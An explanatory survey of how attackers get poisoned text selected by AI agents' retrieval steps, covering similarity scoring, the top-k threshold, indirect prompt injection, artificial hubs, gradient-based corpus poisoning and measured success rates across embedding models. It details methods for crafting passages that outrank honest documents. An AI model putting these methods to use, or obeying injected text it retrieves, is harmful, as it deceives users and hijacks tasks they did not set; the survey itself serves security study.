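# How attackers get untrusted text selected by an AI agent's retrieval step

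## How the retrieval step decides what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that searches, reads and uses tools over several steps to carry out a task for a user. The model's knowledge stops when its training ends and does not cover private material such as a company's files or a person's mail, so agents look things up. The collection an agent searches, called its corpus, can hold millions of texts, but the model can take in only a small number at once, so the retrieval step selects which ones it reads.

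Some of the text in a corpus, such as emails to a company or comments on a public forum, comes from strangers whom the agent's user and operator have no reason to trust. A poisoned document is text that an attacker adds to the corpus, either as a new document or within an existing page, so that the agent will retrieve it. It has no effect on the model until the retrieval step selects it.

### From a question to an action

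Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how to submit a travel reimbursement, an example from *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The agent first needs a search query. It may use the employee's exact words or write its own query. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries before sending them to outside search providers. Deep-research agents, which produce long reports with citations, break a question into parts and may run dozens of web searches. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) points out that nobody knows the wording of those searches in advance.

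A neural network called an embedding model then turns the query into an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The open models that Chang and colleagues tested produce lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. The system has already computed and stored an embedding for every document in the corpus. It scores each document by comparing the document's embedding with the query's. The k highest-scoring documents, called the top k, go into the language model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output. k is small, and experiments often set it to five.

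With those documents in its context, the model answers the employee or acts, for instance by filling in the claim form or sending an email. It may also search again, using what it has read to write the next query. The simplest version, one search followed by one answer, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### How documents get their scores

The score usually comes from one of two formulas. One of them, the dot product, multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a query (3, 4) and a document (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. A document (8, 6) points in the same direction as (4, 3) but is twice as long, and its dot product with the query is 48.

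Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. It divides the dot product by the lengths of both lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The query has length 5 and the two documents have lengths 5 and 10, so the cosine similarities are 24/25 and 48/50, both 0.96. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1. Unlike the dot product, it doesn't give a document a higher score merely because its list is long.

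Keyword search scores a document by the query words it contains. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the document's length. If the query is about "reimbursement", a page about "getting travel costs back" that never uses that word could rank well in embedding search but badly in keyword search. Some systems combine both kinds of score, and some pass the first results to a reranker, a second model that reorders them.

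Web search differs in that the agent's developer usually does not run it. The agent sends a query to a search engine, which ranks pages by a method its owner keeps largely private and returns links with short extracts. These extracts were about 25 words each in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The agent may then open the pages, and can use embeddings to select passages from them. For example, OmniThink, an open-source research agent, cuts the pages it has fetched into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three pieces closest to each section of the report it is writing.

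Outsiders can add text to some corpora far more easily than others. A company's internal documents may have only a few authors, although customer-service records also contain what customers write. Anyone can send a message to a mailbox. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) lists Wikipedia, Reddit comments and open-source software documentation among the web sources that retrieval systems draw on and outsiders can edit. An agent may also search its own memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) explains that many memory systems select notes by similarity. Others load every note instead of selecting some.

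### The selection condition

A new document enters the top k only if it outscores the document that currently holds place k. Take a corpus of three documents that score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.69 against some query, with k = 2. The model reads the first two. A newcomer that scores 0.72 beats one of the three and still goes unread. At 0.75 it takes second place, and the honest document at 0.74 drops out of the model's context. In symbols, write s(q, d) for the score of document d against query q, and s_k(q) for the k-th highest score before the newcomer d* arrives. Ties aside, the newcomer gets in exactly when

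s(q, d*) > s_k(q).

The threshold s_k(q) varies from query to query. Chang and colleagues call it the corpus competition level and measured it with k = 5. It averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a biomedical collection. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, it averaged 0.75 for queries where their attack got a document retrieved and 0.82 for queries where it failed. A larger corpus does not necessarily set a higher threshold, since a million documents about other subjects do nothing to raise the fifth-best score for a query about travel claims. The threshold is high when many honest documents answer the query well and low when hardly any do.

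An outsider normally cannot know the threshold, because it depends on documents the outsider has not seen. Both Chang and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who can add to the corpus but not read it. Such an attacker can only raise a document's score as high as possible, without knowing whether it will pass the threshold. The inequality also has no term for who wrote a document or whether it is true, so the finance department's real expense policy and a forgery of it are ranked only by their scores.

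### Four hurdles for an attacker

Many attackers want the agent to follow their instructions, so they hide them in content that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea as indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the retrieved documents as text, and has no dependable way to tell instructions from data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds that the attacker is a third party and that the user is often the victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fault as one of authority, because a web page's author may decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the task of an agent that visits it.

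A poisoned document can also do harm without containing instructions, and the retrieval step treats both kinds alike. In one demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, a single sentence praising a nonexistent restaurant led the agent to recommend it in its report.

Either way, the attacker must overcome four obstacles. The first is write access, because the text has to get into the corpus. Researchers who study poisoned document stores mostly assume the attacker has this access. Zhang and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for private or curated collections. On a public forum, an ordinary account is enough. Write access can also be indirect. Pulipaka and colleagues study an attacker who cannot access the agent's memory directly but gets the agent to write a false note there while it processes an outside document.

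The document also has to match queries that nobody has asked yet, and how hard that is depends on what the attacker can guess about them. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers who know the exact queries, those who know only the topic, and those who know almost nothing about what people will ask. They consider knowing only the topic the realistic case, since someone who spreads a falsehood about a public figure cares about questions on that figure, however people phrase them.

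The document must then outscore the legitimate documents, which is the selection condition above. Matching and outscoring can conflict, because a text that closely matches one question may match similar questions less well than the legitimate documents do. The last requirement is influence, meaning that once the text is in the context, the model must still accept its claims or follow its instructions.

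*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes between text being relevant enough to be retrieved for a broad range of unseen queries and text swaying the model afterwards. The retrieval step controls matching and outscoring, and research on retrieval attacks is mostly about these two hurdles. Write access depends on who may post where. Work on prompt injection has focused mostly on influence, which depends on the model.

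### Tests that start after retrieval

Many of the best-known tests of prompt injection measure only influence. InjecAgent, an early benchmark, gives the model hostile text directly as the output of a tool. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent choose its own tool calls but puts the hostile text in places that the task requires the agent to read. This practice continues in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent sessions and replayed each one from the point where the hostile text appears.

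Bypassing retrieval makes sense when testing whether a model obeys planted instructions, because a trial in which the model never sees them is wasted. Some tasks also involve hardly any selection. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker waits for a search to bring up the text, from active delivery, such as emailing an assistant that processes each incoming message. The emailed text reaches the model without having to meet a retrieval threshold.

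Such results can mislead readers who take them for the success rate of an attack on a system that searches. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the usual setup a frozen context, in which the experimenter fixes the list of retrieved documents and edits one without moving it. But the edit changes the document's words and embedding, and so its retrieval score. When Yin, Wang and colleagues tested seven published attacks on product recommendation in a searchable corpus, about a fifth of the attacked documents that had ranked tenth before the edit fell out of the top ten. Those documents had an advantage because the system was already retrieving them. Chang and colleagues found that a hostile text written without regard to ranking and added to a large corpus is rarely retrieved at all.

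Even a test that includes retrieval can make it easy for an attacker's text to be retrieved. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. During the main phase, the hostile email reached the model in about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions, but fewer than 1% of submissions achieved the whole attack. The email reached the model so often partly because two of the four levels always put it in the context. In the other two, participants knew how retrieval worked, and their emails competed with a small set of synthetic ones.

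### What the studies measure

Exposure occurs when a poisoned document is among the texts returned to the agent. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the fraction of cases in which the planted page is among the first k that enter the context. Recall at k, an older measure from research on search engines, is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top k. If four documents in the corpus answer a question and the top five include three of them, recall at 5 is 0.75. Chang and colleagues apply the term to a single planted document. Each query then scores 1 or 0, so their average recall is an exposure rate, and high recall, normally a sign of a good search system, means that the attack worked.

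Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's final aim is met. It can be far below exposure. In a follow-up experiment by Zhou and colleagues, all 104 poisoned pages entered the top five, and the researchers could not confirm a single case in which either of two small models carried out the planted task, though four cases stayed ambiguous. When an attack cannot succeed without exposure, the two measures fit together as a product:

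P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success, given exposure)

Zhang and colleagues report how often the agent received the attacker's text separately from how often it then repeated the attacker's claim. With one altered page per topic, the research agent Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs. It named the attacker's invented product or business in about half of those, or 30.7% of all runs. A test with a frozen context skips retrieval, so it estimates only how often the agent repeats the claim once it has received the text.

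Both measures have limitations. A model may give the attacker's preferred answer without any attack, so *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) counts an answer as newly induced only if the model did not give it when the corpus was clean. Exposure does not measure how much honest material is missing. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), which evaluates only the retrieved documents, not answers, compared one planted document per query with five. On NFCorpus, the extra documents mostly pushed out evidence. Exposure rose only from 0.889 to 0.910, while nDCG, which measures how well a ranking puts relevant documents near the top, fell from 0.230 to 0.160.

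The evidence on matching and outscoring comes from several kinds of study. Formal analysis can prove what a similarity score permits, but under assumptions that a deployed system may not meet. Laboratory attacks measure exposure on a fixed corpus with known queries. They come closest to the worst case when they assume full access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the embedding model's internal parameters. Attacks that assume interface access are nearer to an outsider's position, because the attacker can only submit text and see the output. Measurements of agents' own searches show how predictable the queries and the returned pages are, usually without an attack. Experiments and incidents on live services show that something happened in a real product, but outsiders can seldom see why the ranking came out as it did. A test of a defence shows how far exposure falls for the attacks tested,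 and is much stronger evidence if the attacker knew about the defence and could adjust to it.

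## What formal analysis says about fooling similarity search

Similarity scores depend on the geometry of embeddings, so some questions about retrieval attacks can be answered mathematically, without experiments. These include where a document's embedding should lie to enter the top k for as many queries as possible, and how hard it is to find the best document or set of documents.

### Aiming at the average query

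Suppose an attacker can add one document and knows only the topic of future queries, but has a sample of n likely ones. The ideal document would pass the threshold s_k(q) for as many of these queries as possible. Ben-Tov and Sharif start from this goal and explain why an attacker cannot pursue it directly. The thresholds are hidden, and most small edits don't change the number of thresholds the document passes, so the attacker can't tell from that number whether those edits bring the text closer to passing more.

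They therefore replace the number of successes with the document's average similarity to the sample queries. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the query embeddings and v for the document's. With the dot product as the score, the average is

(u₁ · v + … + uₙ · v) / n = m · v, where m = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.

The vector m is the mean of the query embeddings. A document's average score across the n queries equals its score against m, and if the document's embedding v has a fixed length, that score is largest when v points in the same direction as m. The same holds for cosine similarity when every embedding has length 1. The attacker therefore has a single target, and neither the corpus nor the thresholds appear in the formula. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for automated text optimisation, still uses similarity to the average query as the objective in its attack on text retrieval.

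The raw dot product depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction, so a long enough embedding scores higher than all the ordinary ones for every query less than 90 degrees away from it. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the attacker can only exploit direction.

The target m is a list of numbers, so the attacker still needs to find a text whose embedding is close to it. Much of the laboratory work on these attacks is about how to find such a text.

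### Why a narrow topic is easier to capture

A two-dimensional example shows how a document aimed at the mean of several queries can be similar to all of them. Each embedding is an arrow of length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Four queries on a narrow topic lie at −20, −10, 10 and 20 degrees, so their mean points to 0 degrees. A document placed there has a similarity of 0.985 to the inner two queries and 0.940 to the outer two.

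If the queries are spread out to −80, −40, 40 and 80 degrees, their mean still points to 0 degrees, but a document placed there scores 0.766 with the inner two queries and only 0.174 with the outer two. If the threshold is 0.75 for every query, the document enters the top k for two of the four. Moving the document can't increase that number. A score of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so one document can serve only queries within a span of about 83 degrees, and no three of these queries fit within that span.

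The length of m is 0.96 for the narrow group and 0.47 for the wide one. This length equals the average similarity between the queries and a perfectly aligned document. Its square equals the average similarity over all pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself. Queries that resemble one another therefore have a long mean, and a single document can be close to all of them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments are consistent with this. They added ten passages to MS MARCO, all aimed at one topic, and repeated this for eight topics. For six of nine embedding models, at least one of the added passages ranked in the top ten results for more than half of the topic's unseen queries on average. When they targeted MS MARCO's general queries instead, adding a hundred passages put at least one in the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries for most models.

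Average similarity is only a proxy for entering the top k, and a document with a higher average can be retrieved for fewer queries. Suppose the queries lie at −10, 0, 10 and 90 degrees, and a document needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to enter the top k. The query at 90 degrees shifts the mean direction to about 19 degrees. A document there has the highest possible average similarity, 0.78, but passes the threshold only for the queries at 0 and 10 degrees. A document at 0 degrees has a lower average, 0.74, but passes for three queries.

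Ben-Tov and Sharif write at one point that fully maximising a document's average similarity to the queries guarantees it a place in the top k. Ties aside, this is true for a single query under cosine similarity, because no document can score above 1, but it is not true for several queries. They acknowledge in a footnote that the best solution for the average may not be the best for the attack. Their evidence for using the average as a proxy for attack success is empirical. In attacks with one document on one topic, the average similarity rose closely together with the share of unseen queries for which the document reached the top ten.

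### Hubs, natural and artificial

Some documents are retrieved for many queries even though nobody designed them to be. Such documents are called hubs, and *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition. The k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours, and a hub is a point with an unusually large k-occurrence. Hubness is the tendency of a collection to contain hubs. In a search system, N_k(x) is the number of queries for which document x ranks in the top k. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) uses the term anti-hub for an item that queries seldom retrieve.

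Hubness can be severe in ordinary text search. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test that retrieved the top 10 of 100,000 MS MARCO passages for each of 6,980 queries. This gave 69,800 result slots, so about 30% of the passages would have gone unretrieved even if none had appeared twice. With one method of condensing a passage into a single embedding, 97.45% were never retrieved, so about 2,550 passages filled every slot. That method had the worst result in the comparison, but another common method also produced strong hubs.

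Hubs tend to form near the centre of the data, because a central point is fairly close to everything. Many models also crowd text embeddings into a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy. If embeddings of 768 numbers pointed evenly in all directions, two random texts would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) measured the average similarity between pairs of queries in five models and found averages from 0.061 to 0.740. The square roots of these figures give the average similarity that a document aligned with the mean query would have to the queries, which is about 0.25 in the least crowded model and 0.86 in the most crowded one. Legitimate documents also score higher in a crowded space, so the threshold rises too. Ben-Tov and Sharif still suspect that crowded spaces are easier to attack, and the differences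 between the models they measured fit this suspicion.

An attacker who aims at the mean query is in effect building an artificial hub. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) tests this attack mainly on multi-modal search, in which a query in one medium retrieves items in another. In one experiment, 25,000 text captions served as queries to a collection of 5,000 images. With full access to the embedding model and a sample of 100 captions, the researchers altered an image slightly, so that its embedding moved towards the mean caption but people would still see the same picture. The altered image ranked first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

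The mean works so well because it is closer to the queries than the queries are to one another. Two random captions had an average similarity of 0.219, while a caption's average similarity to the mean was 0.454, close to the 0.47 that the square-root rule predicts. Aiming the image at the single most central caption instead of the mean reduced the share of queries for which it ranked first from 85.1% to 11.8%.

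These numbers do not carry over to text search. The model placed images and texts in separate regions, so even the correct image had an average similarity of only 0.311 to its caption. The altered image averaged 0.392 across all captions, so it usually outranked the correct one. When images were used to search for other images, the similarity needed to rank first was higher, and the artificial hub ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. An attacker can also adjust pixels in tiny steps, whereas changing a word moves a text's embedding abruptly. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's text experiments, a single passage aimed at general queries never reached the top ten.

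Hubs that target one topic are a more realistic danger, and they too work better when the targeted queries have similar embeddings. Zhang, Suya and colleagues defined topics in two ways. When they grouped captions with similar embeddings, the hub ranked first for every targeted caption and for 8.6% of captions overall. When they grouped all captions containing a given word, the hub ranked first for only 28.6% of the targeted captions. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their embeddings may vary widely. Topic-specific hubs are also harder to suppress, since a standard correction for natural hubs had little effect on them.

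### Choosing several documents

With a second document, the attacker can reach all four queries in the wide example. Documents at −60 and 60 degrees each score 0.94 with the two queries nearest to them. The attacker must now decide which queries each document should target. There are only seven ways to split four queries into two groups, few enough to try them all, but there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split a hundred.

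Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Ben-Tov and Sharif compare the problem to set cover, a classic NP-hard problem in which one must choose a limited number of sets from a list so that together they contain every element. Here the elements are queries, and each possible document corresponds to the set of queries it would reach. The printed proof does not establish the claim, because it never encodes which sets the original problem allows. The claim may well be true, though, since similar covering problems in geometry are NP-hard.

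An attacker does not need the best possible set of documents. One shortcut is to pick the candidate document that reaches the most queries, then the one that reaches the most of the remaining queries, and so on. For a fixed list of candidates, this greedy rule always reaches at least 63% as many queries as the best possible choice. A simpler shortcut is to group similar queries and aim one document at the mean embedding of each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several such methods on MS MARCO by simulating documents whose embeddings exactly matched their targets. Simple grouping did best overall, even though the greedy methods used information about the corpus that an outsider would lack. The greedy rule did better with few documents and certain models, by about half a percentage point.

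Pathak and Sharma placed ten embeddings close to a single query, and together these took virtually all of its top ten places. Each had a similarity of about 0.98 to the query, against a typical threshold of 0.68. Pathak and Sharma also prove that a filter that sees only incoming documents cannot distinguish such a group from a statistically similar legitimate batch.

### Guaranteeing a place in the top k

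Chang and colleagues study a smaller task with one query and one document, in which the attacker can put a short prefix in front of a fixed message to raise its score. They prove that deciding whether any such prefix raises the score past a given threshold is NP-hard. A fast method for this would also solve subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a given target.

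The proof uses a toy embedding model that adds up each word's contribution. In an example with the numbers 4, 6 and 9 and the target 11, each number becomes a word with the embedding (4, 0), (6, 0) or (9, 0). The message has the embedding (0, 11) and the query (11, 11). A prefix made of the first two words gives a document at (10, 11). The document matches the query's direction exactly only if the chosen numbers add up to 11. The proof sets the similarity threshold at 1 − 1/(20 × 11²), or about 0.9996, so that only an exact sum can pass. No selection from 4, 6 and 9 adds up to 11, so no prefix succeeds.

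But the prefix that misses by one scores 0.9989. Even the word for 4 alone scores 0.91, well above the average thresholds that Chang and colleagues measured in real collections. The difficulty comes from requiring an almost perfect score and has little to do with the hidden corpus, since the problem in the proof stays hard even when the attacker knows the threshold.

Chang and colleagues therefore look for a prefix that scores nearly as well as the best one of the same length. They prove that their search method does this efficiently if the score is a sum of separate contributions from each token, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The number of scores it must compute then grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary's size, whereas trying every ten-token prefix from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10⁴⁷. The additive assumption removes the combinatorial difficulty because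 the best token in one position no longer depends on the others. In the subset-sum construction, the embeddings add up but the cosine similarity does not, which is why both theorems can hold. Real embedding models do not satisfy the assumption exactly, so the theorem helps to explain the method's success but does not guarantee it.

In practice, with ten-token prefixes, the planted document entered the top five for an average of 95.6% of queries across eleven collections.

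NP-hardness offers no protection here because it only means that finding exact solutions is hard in the worst case. Cryptography relies on the stronger property that a problem is hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and neither hardness result shows this for retrieval. An attacker also doesn't need to succeed on every query.

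## Laboratory attacks with full access to the embedding model

With full access to an embedding model, an attacker can calculate how editing a text would change its retrieval score. Many real attackers lack this access, but researchers assume it to measure the worst case.

These attacks try to produce a text whose embedding lies close to the mean embedding of the expected queries. Finding such a text is hard, but an attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a gradient, which estimates how much replacing one word with another would change the text's similarity to that mean. A program starts with arbitrary text, uses the gradient to shortlist promising substitutions, computes the actual similarity each would give, and keeps the best. After many repetitions, the result usually reads as gibberish. The gradient is only a rough guide. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient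 Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) found that it ranked the best substitution first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

### The first experiments

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) was the first paper to use this technique to make a few planted passages appear for a broad range of unseen queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues attacked five embedding models on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They built the passages from one set of queries, tested them on another, and counted a success when at least one planted passage entered the top 20.

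Ten passages misled Contriever, a model trained on unlabelled text, on 98.1% of the Natural Questions queries and 92.2% of the MS MARCO queries. A single passage misled it on 84.2% and 75.2%. Supervised models, which are trained on questions paired with relevant passages, were much harder to mislead. On Natural Questions, ten passages misled ANCE on 14.7% of queries and one version of DPR on 3.8%. With up to 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack misled every model on at least half of the queries.

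Most of these passages carried no message, so they could do little except displace useful results. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage open with a fixed piece of misinformation, the success rate against Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. They also attacked ColBERT, which stores an embedding for every token of a passage instead of one for the whole passage. The attack succeeded on 20.1% of queries with fifty planted passages. The success rate against the keyword formula BM25 was zero, even when they optimised the passages for it.

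### Later optimisers and a reproduction

The 2023 method picks a position in the text at random and looks for a better word there. Su and colleagues' method compares candidate words across all positions at once. With one planted passage, this change raised the success rate against ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. It made almost no difference against DPR, where the success rate stayed below 13% in every test on these two datasets.

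These figures look far worse for ANCE than the 1.0% that Zhong and colleagues reported for one passage on Natural Questions, probably because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of only 10,000 passages. Most queries therefore had few relevant, genuine passages for the planted one to outrank. The results show that one optimiser is better than another, but they are weak evidence of how often either would succeed in a full collection.

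Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the 2023 code and broadly confirmed its results. The large exception was Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever with further supervised training on MS MARCO, which was much more vulnerable than first reported. One passage misled it on 48.4% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li and colleagues suspect a typo but had received no reply from the original authors. A single typo can't be the whole explanation, because all six figures for this model were higher in the rerun. With fifty passages on MS MARCO, the rate was 95.3% instead of 34.9%. DPR's results moved the other way. With fifty passages on Natural Questions, the rate for the DPR version that had seemed most resistant was 7.0% instead of 18.8%.

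With the correction, the 2023 results no longer suggest that supervised training protects a model, because Contriever-MS has had such training and is still easy to fool. The weakness appears to be specific to the Contriever family.

The reproduction also cut the time needed to make a passage from four hours to fifteen minutes by using the mean of a batch of queries instead of each query in turn. Success with a single passage varied widely between runs. For Contriever-MS, it averaged 44.6% over five runs with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a result from one passage and one run is not very reliable.

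### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif made the most thorough measurements. They attacked nine models at each of three levels of attacker knowledge: the exact query, the topic, and almost nothing. They also set a stricter standard than the earlier studies. A planted passage must rank in the top ten among MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, and it must open with a message that the attacker chooses and the optimiser may not alter.

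When the attacker knew the exact query, one passage per query was enough to rank first in every test, across 50 queries and nine models. The attacker's message alone never reached the top ten. Adding a copy of the query to the message worked for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model, so an attacker who knows the query has a fair chance even without access to the model.

For the other two levels, the table shows the share of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage entered the top ten.

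| Model | Score | Topic known, 1 passage | Topic known, 10 passages | Almost nothing known, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
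| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

For the middle level, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter. They gave the attacker half of the queries on each topic and tested on the other half. Copying known queries into a single passage now failed completely on every model except Contriever, where it worked for 16% of queries. The 2023 method did better, but still much worse than the new one. With one passage on E5, for example, it worked for 17% of queries, compared with 43% for the new method. Much of this gap arises because the older method optimises tokens, but an attacker can only submit text, which the model often splits into different tokens.

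At the third level, the attacker had a sample of 25,000 general queries. A planted passage reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of general queries on four models, less than 5% on three, and far more than 20% on the two Contriever models. These results are more mixed than Ben-Tov and Sharif's summary, which gives 5% to 20% for most models.

Ten planted passages make up about 0.00011% of MS MARCO, and a hundred make up about 0.0011%. Planted passages don't compete with passages on other subjects, so their number is more informative than their share of the corpus.

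Attacks can also succeed on subjects that many passages already cover. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten passages promoting it in MS MARCO, where about 115,000 passages contain words such as "iPhone" or "Apple". They also added 200 passages promoting real brands. With E5 as the embedding model, the invented brand appeared in the top ten results for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone, about as often as the iPhone. Ten plain copies of the same advertisement never appeared in the top ten.

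### Unseen queries and other collections

Some of the unseen queries resembled ones the attacker already had, since people often ask the same popular questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test for two topics on the 30% of queries least like any the attacker knew. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries, so most of the effect did not depend on near-duplicates. Queries written by a language model sometimes worked almost as well as the real sample.

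Planted passages also work in collections other than the one they were made for. Fifty passages that Zhong and colleagues built from Natural Questions queries misled Contriever on 94.1% of questions in a financial collection and 69.6% in a collection of arguments. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw passages carry over between collections on other models too. The passages did especially well in specialised collections, perhaps because a diverse set of source queries already covers a narrow subject.

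Attack success can depend as much on the test set as on the model. With a hundred passages aimed at general queries, success against E5 was 9.5% on MS MARCO and 45.4% on Natural Questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to MS MARCO's more challenging queries. Natural Questions also has fewer than a third as many passages as MS MARCO.

### Why some models are easier to fool

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that models using the dot product are more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. The dot product gives higher scores to longer embeddings. In the reproduction by Li and colleagues, the passages planted against Contriever had embeddings with an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the query would outscore an ordinary passage with a cosine similarity of 1, since 8.51 ×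 0.2 is 1.70.

The statistical link between dot-product similarity and attack success is weaker than the mechanism suggests. ANCE and mMPNet both use the dot product, yet on known topics they resisted the attack better than Arctic and E5, which use cosine similarity. Without the two Contriever models, the average success rate with one passage on a known topic is 27% for dot-product models and 26% for cosine models. The dot product makes a model more vulnerable only if some text can produce an unusually long embedding, and models differ in whether that is possible. Against Dragon+, another dot-product model, the planted passages' embeddings were only 8% longer than ordinary ones. ANCE rescales each embedding as its last step, which probably keeps the lengths within a narrow range.

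The closest to a controlled comparison is between mMPNet and aMPNet, which share a base network. With ten passages, the dot-product version was about twice as vulnerable (55.6% against 26.5%). But the two models also differ in their later training and in how they condense a text into one embedding, so the similarity score may not explain the gap.

The other suspected factor is how close together a model places its embeddings. E5 gives even unrelated texts a high similarity, while MiniLM spreads its embeddings out, and E5 was consistently easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether this difference in spacing is the cause.

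A later paper, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), found that crowding among a model's embeddings was a good predictor of how badly it copes with surface changes such as misspelt queries. However, training a model to spread its embeddings more evenly did not consistently make it more robust, so crowding may be useful mainly as a warning sign.

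The same 2026 study found that embedding models built from large language models resist full-access attacks better than the older, smaller kind. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested newer models, using ten planted passages on a known topic. With a small model from the Qwen3 family, a planted passage reached the top ten for 43% of queries, compared with an average of 54% for the seven older models outside the Contriever family. The rate for Stella, a larger model also built from a language model, was 20%, lower than for any of the nine older models. Success varied widely by topic, from 26% on iPhones to 74% on Harry Potter for the Qwen3 model.

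A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. To tell these apart, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an ideal attacker whose passages exactly match their target embeddings. With a hundred passages, this attacker succeeded on only 1.3% of general queries against MiniLM, so MiniLM's embeddings are hard to cover. Against Arctic it reached 81%, compared with 19% for the real attack. Arctic's apparent robustness therefore depends largely on the difficulty of finding the right words, and a better optimiser could reduce it. On known topics, the real attack already achieved most of the ideal attacker's success rate.

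### The trouble with Contriever

Many well-known attacks on retrieval-augmented generation were tested on Contriever, so it matters that this model is unusually easy to mislead. In small-corpus tests by Su and colleagues, a single passage made by trying random words, without using the gradient, misled Contriever on 80% of Natural Questions queries. The same method misled ANCE on 31% of queries and one version of DPR on under 2%.

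Contriever is vulnerable partly because its embeddings are long. Another reason may be that its developers did not train it on MS MARCO. It also performs poorly as a search model there, with an nDCG of 0.21, while the other eight models score between 0.37 and 0.42. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that models are easier to attack on kinds of queries missing from their training data. This can't be the main reason, though, since Contriever-MS was trained on MS MARCO and is almost as vulnerable when the attacker knows the topic.

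MiniLM and aMPNet had by far the most downloads of the nine models in August 2024, and they were the two hardest to attack. An experiment that uses only Contriever therefore provides little evidence about most deployed systems.

### Attacks that assume no target query

The attacks described so far all start from a sample of queries. Li and colleagues instead grouped similar documents in the corpus and aimed a planted passage at the middle of each group. They added passages equal to 0.01% of each of two small collections, about one passage in the first and six in the second. With both Contriever models, at least one planted passage entered the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The attack barely affected DPR and Dragon+.

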